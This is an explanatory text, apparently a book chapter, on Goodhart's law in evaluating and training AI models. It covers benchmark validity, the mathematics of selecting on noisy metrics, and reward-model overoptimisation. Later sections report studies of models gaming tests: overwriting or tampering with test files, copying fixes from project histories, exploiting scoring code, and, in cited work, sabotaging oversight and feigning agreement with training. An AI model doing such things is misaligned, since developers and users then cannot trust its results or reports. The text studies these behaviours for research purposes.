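Before seeing the results, the company then sets a minimum standard for each metric, considering who would be affected by failures. For example, it might accept the assistant handing 15% of easy cases to staff, but allow false statements about refunds in at most one in 500 transcripts.

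People can game a minimum level too. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals responded to targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room, made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

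The survey was useful because it did not depend on the hospitals' own records. A developer should likewise keep one measure that nobody optimises. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an AI agent tries to improve scientific machine-learning models but has no access to the final test data. A separate agent computes the score with standard code, and a third checks the first agent's work for signs of gaming. The support company could have experts read 50 random transcripts a month and keep their verdicts out of training, version choices and staff bonuses. If the pass rate rises for several months and the experts' verdicts don't improve, the company should suspect the grader. Once the company starts using those verdicts to choose versions, it needs another measure that nobody optimises.

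### Does the test measure the right ability?

A grader can agree with experts on every transcript and still produce a misleading score if the tasks don't require the ability the developer cares about. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) say that GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They want more justification for treating it as a measure of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

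One way to check what a benchmark measures is to see which other tests rank models in the same order. Desai and colleagues did this for 48 benchmarks, including BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. However, the method can't prove that a test is invalid, since tests that measure different kinds of bias may rank models differently.

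Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks and supported its claims. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate because the experts agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The percentages also reflect only what the papers reported, and a test may be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is.

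Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to look for faults in ten popular benchmarks for agents, and ran experiments to confirm the problems. They distinguish two kinds of validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

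Some of the faults were large, and they could raise or lower scores. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which made one agent's score on that part 28 points too low. Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general, but popularity evidently doesn't guarantee a sound test.

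### Does it help to use many metrics?

Thomas and Uminsky advise using several metrics, because it is harder to game them all at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and client service. Using several metrics can help because a shortcut that raises one often lowers another, and a developer who looks at both may notice.

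The gain depends on the metrics having different faults. Suppose *k* metrics each equal the goal plus a discrepancy with variance σ², and any two discrepancies have correlation ρ. The discrepancy in their average has variance

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*.

With ten uncorrelated metrics, this is 0.1σ². With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.55σ², and adding more metrics cannot bring it below 0.5σ². High correlations are plausible when the same kind of grader computes all the metrics. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted how similarly they ranked models, while in the same analysis a shared subject did not. If a grader reads only the final reply, none of its ten scores will show that the refund was never sent.

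Thomas and Uminsky also warn against combining the slate of metrics into a single score. Suppose the support company computes 0.7*A* + 0.3*B*, where *A* is the grader's pass rate and *B* is the percentage of customers who don't come back with the same problem. The old version has *A* = 75 and *B* = 90, which gives 79.5. The new one has *A* = 90 and *B* = 65, which gives 82.5. The total has improved even though the share of customers coming back has risen from 10% to 35%, because each extra point of *A* makes up for a loss of more than two points of *B*. A developer or a training procedure that maximises the total will raise whichever part is easiest to raise. Requiring *B* to be at least 85 would have ruled out the new version.

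A single number is hard to avoid. Clifford Chance still had to turn its seven criteria into one bonus for each lawyer, and a training procedure needs one reward. But the company can train on one number and judge the result by several, each with its own minimum.

Using more metrics also makes it more likely that at least one will improve by chance. If a new version is no better than the old one, and each of 20 independent metrics has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by accident, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A team that reports only its best results will therefore often report improvements that aren't real. It should decide beforehand which metrics it will use to judge the new version, and publish the results for the others as well.

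## How far a metric can be pushed before the goal stops improving

The equation M = G + ξ, used earlier to separate value from luck in the pull-request counts, is also the simplest way to study how strongly a developer can select on a metric before the goal stops improving. Here G is the true value of a candidate, such as a single answer, a version of a model or one setting of its parameters, and M is its score. The developer keeps the fraction α of candidates with the highest M, so a smaller α means stronger optimisation pressure. She cares about the average G of the candidates she keeps.

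### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. The formula used earlier for the developer with 30 pull requests comes from this case. Let

r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

The covariance of G with M is Var(G), because ξ is independent of G, and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(ξ). The quantity G − rM therefore has zero covariance with M. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so M carries no information about G − rM, which averages zero in any group that the developer chooses by M alone. It follows that

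average G of those chosen = r × average M of those chosen.

If both variances are 1, r is one half. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of M is √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages about 3.55 and the winner's true value about 1.77. The average score is twice the average true value, but the winner is still better on average than a candidate picked at random, whose true value would average zero. Selecting on G directly would have raised the winner's average true value to 2.51, so selecting on the noisy metric achieved 71% of the possible gain.

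With 10,000 candidates, the winning score averages about 5.45 and the true value about 2.72. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds less than 1 to the true value. The returns shrink but never turn negative, because the true value always averages half the score.

The metric is worse at ranking the top candidates than at ranking the whole pool. Its correlation with G is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern *benign* Goodhart, in which the correlation among the selected candidates tends to zero while their average G keeps rising. A developer who examined only the top candidates might decide that the metric was nearly worthless, even though it had been useful for finding them.

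### When high scores come mostly from error

A very high score can come from a very good candidate or from a very large error. Which is more likely depends on the *tails* of the goal G and the error ξ, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but under a power law, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times rarer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of strong selection depends on these tails.

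El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when more optimisation becomes useless and *strong* when it does harm. As an example of the weak form, suppose that a candidate's score is the goal G plus an error ξ, where G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ξ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. Once the developer keeps fewer than 10% of candidates, the average G of those kept reaches 0.90 and stays there. Raising the threshold further increases their average score but not their average G, because it removes the same proportion of candidates at every level of G.

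Suppose the errors follow a power law instead of an exponential distribution, so that ξ is at least 0.1 and the probability that it exceeds any larger value *x* is (0.1/*x*)³.

| Candidates kept | Average G |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 8% | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in a million | 0.52 |

Average G peaks when about the top 8% of candidates are selected and falls as selection gets stricter, a pattern called strong Goodhart. When the threshold is 11, a candidate with a G of 1 needs an error of 10 to pass, and a candidate with a G of 0 needs an error of 11. These errors are almost equally likely, so selection is nearly random.

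Average G doesn't fall below 0.50 in this example, and it can't do so whenever ξ is independent of G. A better candidate always needs less luck to pass the same threshold, so selecting by M is never worse on average than picking at random. The harm consists of losing gains that milder selection had already made. (Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when G falls to its minimum, so they would call this example weak.)

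Selection can also become more reliable as it gets stricter. If a few candidates are far better than the rest and the metric's errors are modest, the highest score almost certainly belongs to one of those few. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the metric's error, the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter.

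They offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies, which is to keep no smaller a fraction than

α = √(ρ⁻² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between M and G across all candidates. This equals ε, the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. The reasoning is easiest to see when G is spread evenly. The top 10% of candidates by G differ from each other by at most a tenth of the full range, and if the errors are about that size, further selection mostly compares errors. For the normal case, they give a different limit, α above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)).

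| Correlation ρ | Smallest α, heavy-tailed ξ | Smallest α, normal ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 1 in 50 billion |

Under the heavy-tailed rule, a developer who wants to keep only the top 1% needs a correlation of 0.99995 between the metric and the goal, which few metrics could plausibly reach.

These limits mean different things. The normal limit marks roughly where M stops ranking the selected candidates well, but G keeps rising beyond it. In the best-of-100 example, ε is 1 and the limit is 61%, yet choosing the top 1% was clearly worthwhile.

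The heavy-tailed rule does concern harm to the goal, but it gives only an order of magnitude. In the power-law example above, ρ is about 0.96 and the rule sets the stopping point at the top 30%, where average G is 0.84, but the developer could have continued to the top 8% and reached 0.92. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a case in which the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws. There, the harm begins at about one candidate in four million, while the rule sets the stopping point at one in 256. A developer who follows the rule may therefore give up a lot of improvement needlessly.

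### When the error depends on the goal

The results so far assume that the error ξ is independent of the goal G, which is often implausible. If a support assistant confirms a refund it never sent, the false confirmation makes the transcript worse and the grader more likely to overrate it. Some of the worst transcripts then have the largest errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. If G and ξ are jointly normal with covariance *c*, each extra point on the selection threshold eventually adds

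(Var(G) + *c*) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2*c*)

points of average G. Setting *c* to zero gives the earlier ratio *r*. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the benign result as long as G varies more than ξ. In fact, a jointly normal model has no turning point at all, because average G is a straight-line function of M. If the line slopes upwards, more selection always helps, and if it slopes downwards, the metric was misleading from the start. A goal that first improves and then gets worse requires some departure from joint normality.

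A negative covariance *c* usually raises the true value behind each point of score, which Majka and El-Mhamdi count as an improvement, but it also narrows the spread of scores, so the best of 100 candidates won't score as high. With variances of 1 for G and 0.5 for ξ, the top scorer's true value averages 1.85 if *c* is −0.3, 2.05 if it is zero and 2.25 if it is 0.3. A developer with a fixed number of candidates therefore does better with the positive covariance.

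Without normality, dependence between the error ξ and the goal G can do much more damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where ξ is heavy-tailed and the candidates with the smallest G have the largest errors. Strong selection on the metric then drives G to its minimum, which is worse than picking at random. G falls faster when the tail of ξ is lighter, so heavier tails are not always worse.

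El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an even more extreme example, in which G falls without limit as selection gets stricter. At every level of G, the errors average zero and have the same variance. The only difference is that worse candidates have errors with thicker tails. A developer who checked the average and variance of her grader's errors at each quality level would find nothing wrong.

Heavy tails aren't necessary either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a metric that is exact for very good and very bad candidates and noisy for those in between. G is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and when it lies between −1 and 1, the metric adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the top third of candidates gives an average G of about 0.74, but keeping the top 5% gives only 0.34. Most of the highest scores belong to middling candidates with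 lucky errors, because truly excellent candidates are rarer than errors of that size. (Under extreme selection the average slowly climbs towards 1, the top of the noisy group. The paper gives this limit as zero, which appears to be a mistake.)

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a simulation in which unequal noise has a similar effect. One of 100 options reliably pays about 0.9, and the payoffs of the others vary. Counting only payoffs above a fairly high threshold as successes helps pick out the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, the method favours volatile options that have poor average payoffs but occasionally pay a very large amount.

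### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, which compares the new probabilities P of each output with the old ones Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Developers hope the reward model is accurate for outputs like those it was trained on, so a model that stays close to its starting point can't exploit the errors much.

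Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model produces an output with a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new model behaves the same way, except that one in every 1,000 of its outputs has a reward above 10,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 because the change affects so few outputs. By choosing rarer outputs with even larger rewards, the new model can reach any average reward while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If the huge rewards come from errors, the outputs are on average no more useful than before. With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50.

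The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve the outputs. They also prove that overoptimisation doesn't occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound. Loosening the penalty then raises true value without limit.

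They then measured the tails of two openly available reward models, which researchers have seldom done. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and with the larger one they also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normal, although one set of results on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for text with extreme rewards found nothing that would make the trick above work. Using the highest-reward text it found in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

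This evidence is limited because it measures rewards rather than errors, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them. The search also covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the reward models were small. But if the errors are light-tailed, the independence assumption must be false, since earlier experiments with reward models found overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation. Developers should therefore worry at least as much about which outputs their reward model overrates as about how large its errors can get.

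### Can a developer know where to stop?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these theorems to argue for a principled limit on optimisation in general-purpose AI. They argue that developers can't write down everything they want, so the training objective always differs from the goal, and limited data and imperfect training widen the gap. The consequences depend on the tails of ξ relative to those of G, which nobody can know because nobody can express G mathematically. The discrepancy can also grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out, which makes thin tails unlikely and strong Goodhart a plausible default. Since developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, they could stop training early, with a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity.

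The argument is too quick to conclude that an imperfect metric is harmful. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a metric that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The theorems cover a handful of distributions and don't establish how often trained models resemble any of them. They also treat optimisation as keeping the top fraction of a fixed population, but gradient descent can reach parameter settings that random sampling would practically never produce, so it is unclear what α a training run corresponds to. Maier and colleagues call the strong regime "plausible", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

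Their claim that the breaking point can't be located is also too strong for narrow tasks. A developer who can't write G as a formula can still have experts score a sample of outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a scored sample to decide how many answers a system should generate before it picks the one with the highest proxy score. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, uses outputs with both proxy and true scores to estimate the average true score for each possible number of answers, then finds where that average stops rising. The algorithm was tested on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using a stronger reward model for the true scores. When the true score rose and then fell, HedgeTune found a number of answers near the peak.

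A developer who uses methods of this kind and finds one peak in the average true score can't be sure that it is the only one. In the example with the noisy middle group, average G rises, falls and then slowly rises again, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar pattern in numerical calculations for another distribution. Khalaf and colleagues state that the average true score has at most one turning point under these methods, which would make the peak easy to find, but their claim seems too general.

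A developer may even be able to set a limit before training, from the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study reward models trained on *N* comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. If the true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the developer allows a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

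σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pN*)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, a larger *K* can't raise this ceiling and only adds to the risk of exploiting errors. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, and a hundred times as many comparisons would justify raising *K* by only about 4.6.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. However, the comparisons came from a large reward model that also defined the true reward, so any errors in them were random. If human raters consistently prefer longer answers whether or not they are better, the reward model will learn the same bias from more comparisons, and the formula will still give a larger *K*. Developers also don't know *p*, so the formula is more useful for predicting how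 the limit should grow than for calculating its value.

These methods don't cover the case that worries Maier and colleagues most, a system that acts on its own and learns to resist correction. A sample of 200 expert judgements contains almost no information about events that occur once in a million outputs, and nobody can collect true scores for irreversible outcomes. Maier and colleagues' claim that the breaking point can't be found in advance is much more convincing for such systems.

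*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives another argument for a limit, one that doesn't depend on tails. It models an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever leads to the outcome with the highest proxy reward. The proxy has to identify a safe outcome and many alternatives, because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular one. It therefore needs roughly as much information as it takes to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests this could be millions or billions of terabytes. If the proxy contains less, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts without knowing anything about its environment or what people want.

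Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information a proxy contains, there is some proxy of that size that does better than no optimisation when it is optimised by some limited amount. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because real outcomes often resemble each other. A second version lets outcomes within a group share the same value, but the groups must still be independent. The proof shows that a useful level of optimisation exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

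Stopping early with a safety margin has the same difficulty, since a developer can't tell whether the margin is large enough without estimating where the goal, G, stops improving. When failures are reversible, she can optimize the metric further in small steps, have experts score the new outputs after each step, and stop when G no longer improves. When a failure could be irreversible, she can't risk finding that point by passing it, so she would have to stop while G was still improving.

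## Training against a metric

When a developer trains a language model on human preferences, the metric is itself a model, and the developer has to stop training when true quality peaks. Researchers have measured the rise and fall of true quality most carefully in this setting.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Suppose the support company wants its assistant to write better replies. It starts with a model that already writes passable ones, has it answer each customer message twice, and asks a person which answer is better. After collecting many thousands of these comparisons, the company trains a reward model, which reads a message and a reply and outputs one number, *r*. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, converts two such numbers into a prediction:

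P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula gives replies A and B equal chances of being chosen if their scores are equal, and gives A a 95% chance if its score is 3 points higher. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice, and gradient descent lowers the average loss. People compare replies but don't give them absolute marks. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions.

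The company can then optimise the reward in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the assistant writes *n* replies to each message and the company sends the one that scores highest. The assistant's parameters don't change. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely, then repeats the process with new replies from the adjusted assistant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this differs from training on a fixed set of examples, because the assistant learns from its own current output. The reward model soon scores replies unlike any that people compared.

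The KL divergence, introduced earlier, measures how far the assistant has moved from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on *n*:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Choosing the best of 10 replies gives a KL divergence of 1.4, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

### The founding measurement

To measure how true quality changes during optimisation, researchers would need human judgements at every stage, which would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which they kept back 10% for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimised a language model against each proxy, and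 scored the results with the gold model.

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling closely followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies per message, *n* | Distance, *d* | Gold reward, R |
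|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

With these values, answer quality peaks at about 147 replies. A developer who generated 60,000 would use about 400 times as much compute and get a worse answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, a *d* of about 2.4. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and the formula still fitted, which is much better evidence than a curve drawn through points already known. For reinforcement learning they found a different shape,

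R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

which peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). It can't be right close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the proxies predicted little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

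Independent, normally distributed errors can't make the true reward fall, so something else must cause the decline. Gao and colleagues think it comes mostly from answers that lie outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They report that models in their other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

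Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, the KL penalty. It let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but not a higher gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. KL is also a poor scale for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement.

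### What a synthetic judge leaves out

In these experiments, the answer with the higher gold-model score is correct by definition. Human comparisons add another source of error, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Because the experiments leave out such mistakes, they probably understate the problem. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may share errors that the gold scores would not show.

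The basic pattern has held up well. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it also appears in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, sometimes before the model has finished one pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the role of data, but later work by Aouad and colleagues has made it clearer. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their formula, given earlier, contains the square root of a logarithm, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 adds slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm fit equally well for the smallest proxy. However, they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a model.

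The effect of the trained model's own size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists mixed later results. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model, and in another, more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. Developers therefore can't assume a limit they found with a small model will suit a larger one.

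### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point with geometry. It describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces. Any reward rises at a constant rate in one direction across this solid. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is.

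We can picture behaviours as points on a map, where the true reward increases to the east and the proxy increases in the direction 60° north of east. Training starts in the middle and follows the proxy, so each step of length 1 adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. It then reaches the edge of the possible behaviours, which runs 20° west of north. Each step north along this edge still adds 0.64 to the proxy but subtracts 0.34 from the true reward.

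A developer can use the falling gain in the proxy to decide when to stop training. Suppose she knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that she avoids any decline in the true reward if she stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its unobstructed rate. A step at an angle φ to the proxy could be at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward, and it does harm if that sum exceeds 90°. The proxy's gain, as a fraction of its unobstructed rate, is cos φ, which falls below sin θ when φ + θ passes 90°. On the map, the gain drops to 0.64, which is below sin 60° (0.87), so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is highest.

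They tested this in small simulated worlds such as grids and random networks of states. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The stopping rule prevented every one of these declines, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. If the developer underestimates θ, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

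The 19.3% comes from randomly generated rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real training runs decline, but it helps in interpreting a theorem that people often overread. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that if two rewards rank behaviours differently and neither is constant, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, cites this work and calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation. The theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, and in four-fifths of Karwowski's cases, optimising the proxy caused no decline.

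### Training with automatic graders

Developers can avoid the errors of a learned reward model by using a program that checks the answer. For coding, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect bug reports and their fixes from public projects, restore each project to its state before the fix, and ask the model to fix the bug. They reward the model if its fix passes hidden tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it.

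Passing the tests is only a proxy for a correct repair. Known exploits include changing or deleting the tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, and making the program exit early and report success. The model may also find the original fix in the project's history, because developers often copy the entire history and reset only the files to an earlier date. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in its early training runs took fixes from project histories and copied finished code from elsewhere in the environment.

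To measure how often such behaviour occurs, the Qwen team used an automated review to look for suspicious actions in a Qwen model's runs on the training tasks. The team had already removed later history from the projects and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
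| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with lower success rates, perhaps because the model tried them on harder tasks or because earlier fixes had closed the loopholes. Retrieving a solution was rare, but it was associated with a pass rate 12 points above the average. Training reinforces whatever passes, so this behaviour is more concerning than the more common ones that pass less often.

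### Habits that outlast training

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that models also use exploits outside the environments where they learned them. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI-research tasks. The model received no reward for its scores, so METR takes any exploits as evidence of what the model had learned in training. METR found exploits in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the whole scoring program.

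Misunderstanding explains some of these cases but not all. After one exploit, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR also tested four additional instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, the model still produced an exploit in 14 of the 20 runs. METR raises the possibility that the model treated these tasks as puzzles in which unusual solutions were allowed.

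METR's tests can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because they include no version of o3 without it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The comparison used eight settings that offered an unintended way to score well. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a support agent could share its rating link with friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones.

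All four models exploited the settings more often after the training, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the training's emphasis on mathematics and code. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some of the earlier models struggled with the complicated settings and couldn't have carried out the exploit. But the rate rose in seven of the eight settings, including some where the exploit required hardly any skill. Forbidding the exploit, or giving the model a way to abandon the task, substantially reduced the rate in these tests. METR's weaker result may therefore be specific to o3 or to its task.

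A model can also learn to exploit a metric before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its answer and the test that checks it. The proxy reward is for passing the test, and the true reward, which is not used in training, is for correct arithmetic. Only two of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to exploit the game.

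The researchers then trained the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, as many developers do. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models that had not cheated before learned to do so during reinforcement learning. One cheated in 96% of its answers, while its true reward fell. At least one other model, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat.

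To test whether the share of cheating examples was responsible, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% cheating. The models trained with 5% cheating were the slowest to start exploiting the game. The paper also reports that the behaviour carried over to ordinary coding tests. One company's training mistakes could therefore plausibly reach another company's model through contaminated examples.

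Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model for exploiting a metric also changes its behaviour on other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite experiments, including work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, in which rewarding exploits led models to sabotage code and oversight or to feign agreement with their training. If this holds generally, a loophole in a coding test could damage behaviour that the test doesn't measure, and a developer who looked only at coding results would miss it.

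### What the remedies cost

Stopping early costs little to carry out, apart from the lost improvements already described. Another remedy is to refresh the reward model. The developer collects new comparisons on the current model's answers, trains a new reward model, and continues. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if she covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages. The final gold reward rises by

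β*d* ln *k*.

At the peak for a single reward model, the gold reward equals β*d*, so splitting the same total distance into four stages would multiply it by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same at each stage and that distances add up, and it relies on the formula at short distances, where the formula becomes unreliable. Refreshing the reward model doesn't reduce the part of the gap due to ordinary noise, and each stage needs fresh human judgements, which are the expensive part of the process.

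The developer can also combine several reward models in an ensemble. If one overrates an answer because of a quirk, the others may not, so disagreement between their scores shows where the score is unreliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. As with any set of metrics, an ensemble doesn't help with errors that all its members share. It also needs several scores for every answer, and if it marks down answers its members disagree on, it can penalise good answers of an unfamiliar kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists merging as another approach. Merging combines the parameters of several models into one model, which avoids the extra scoring.

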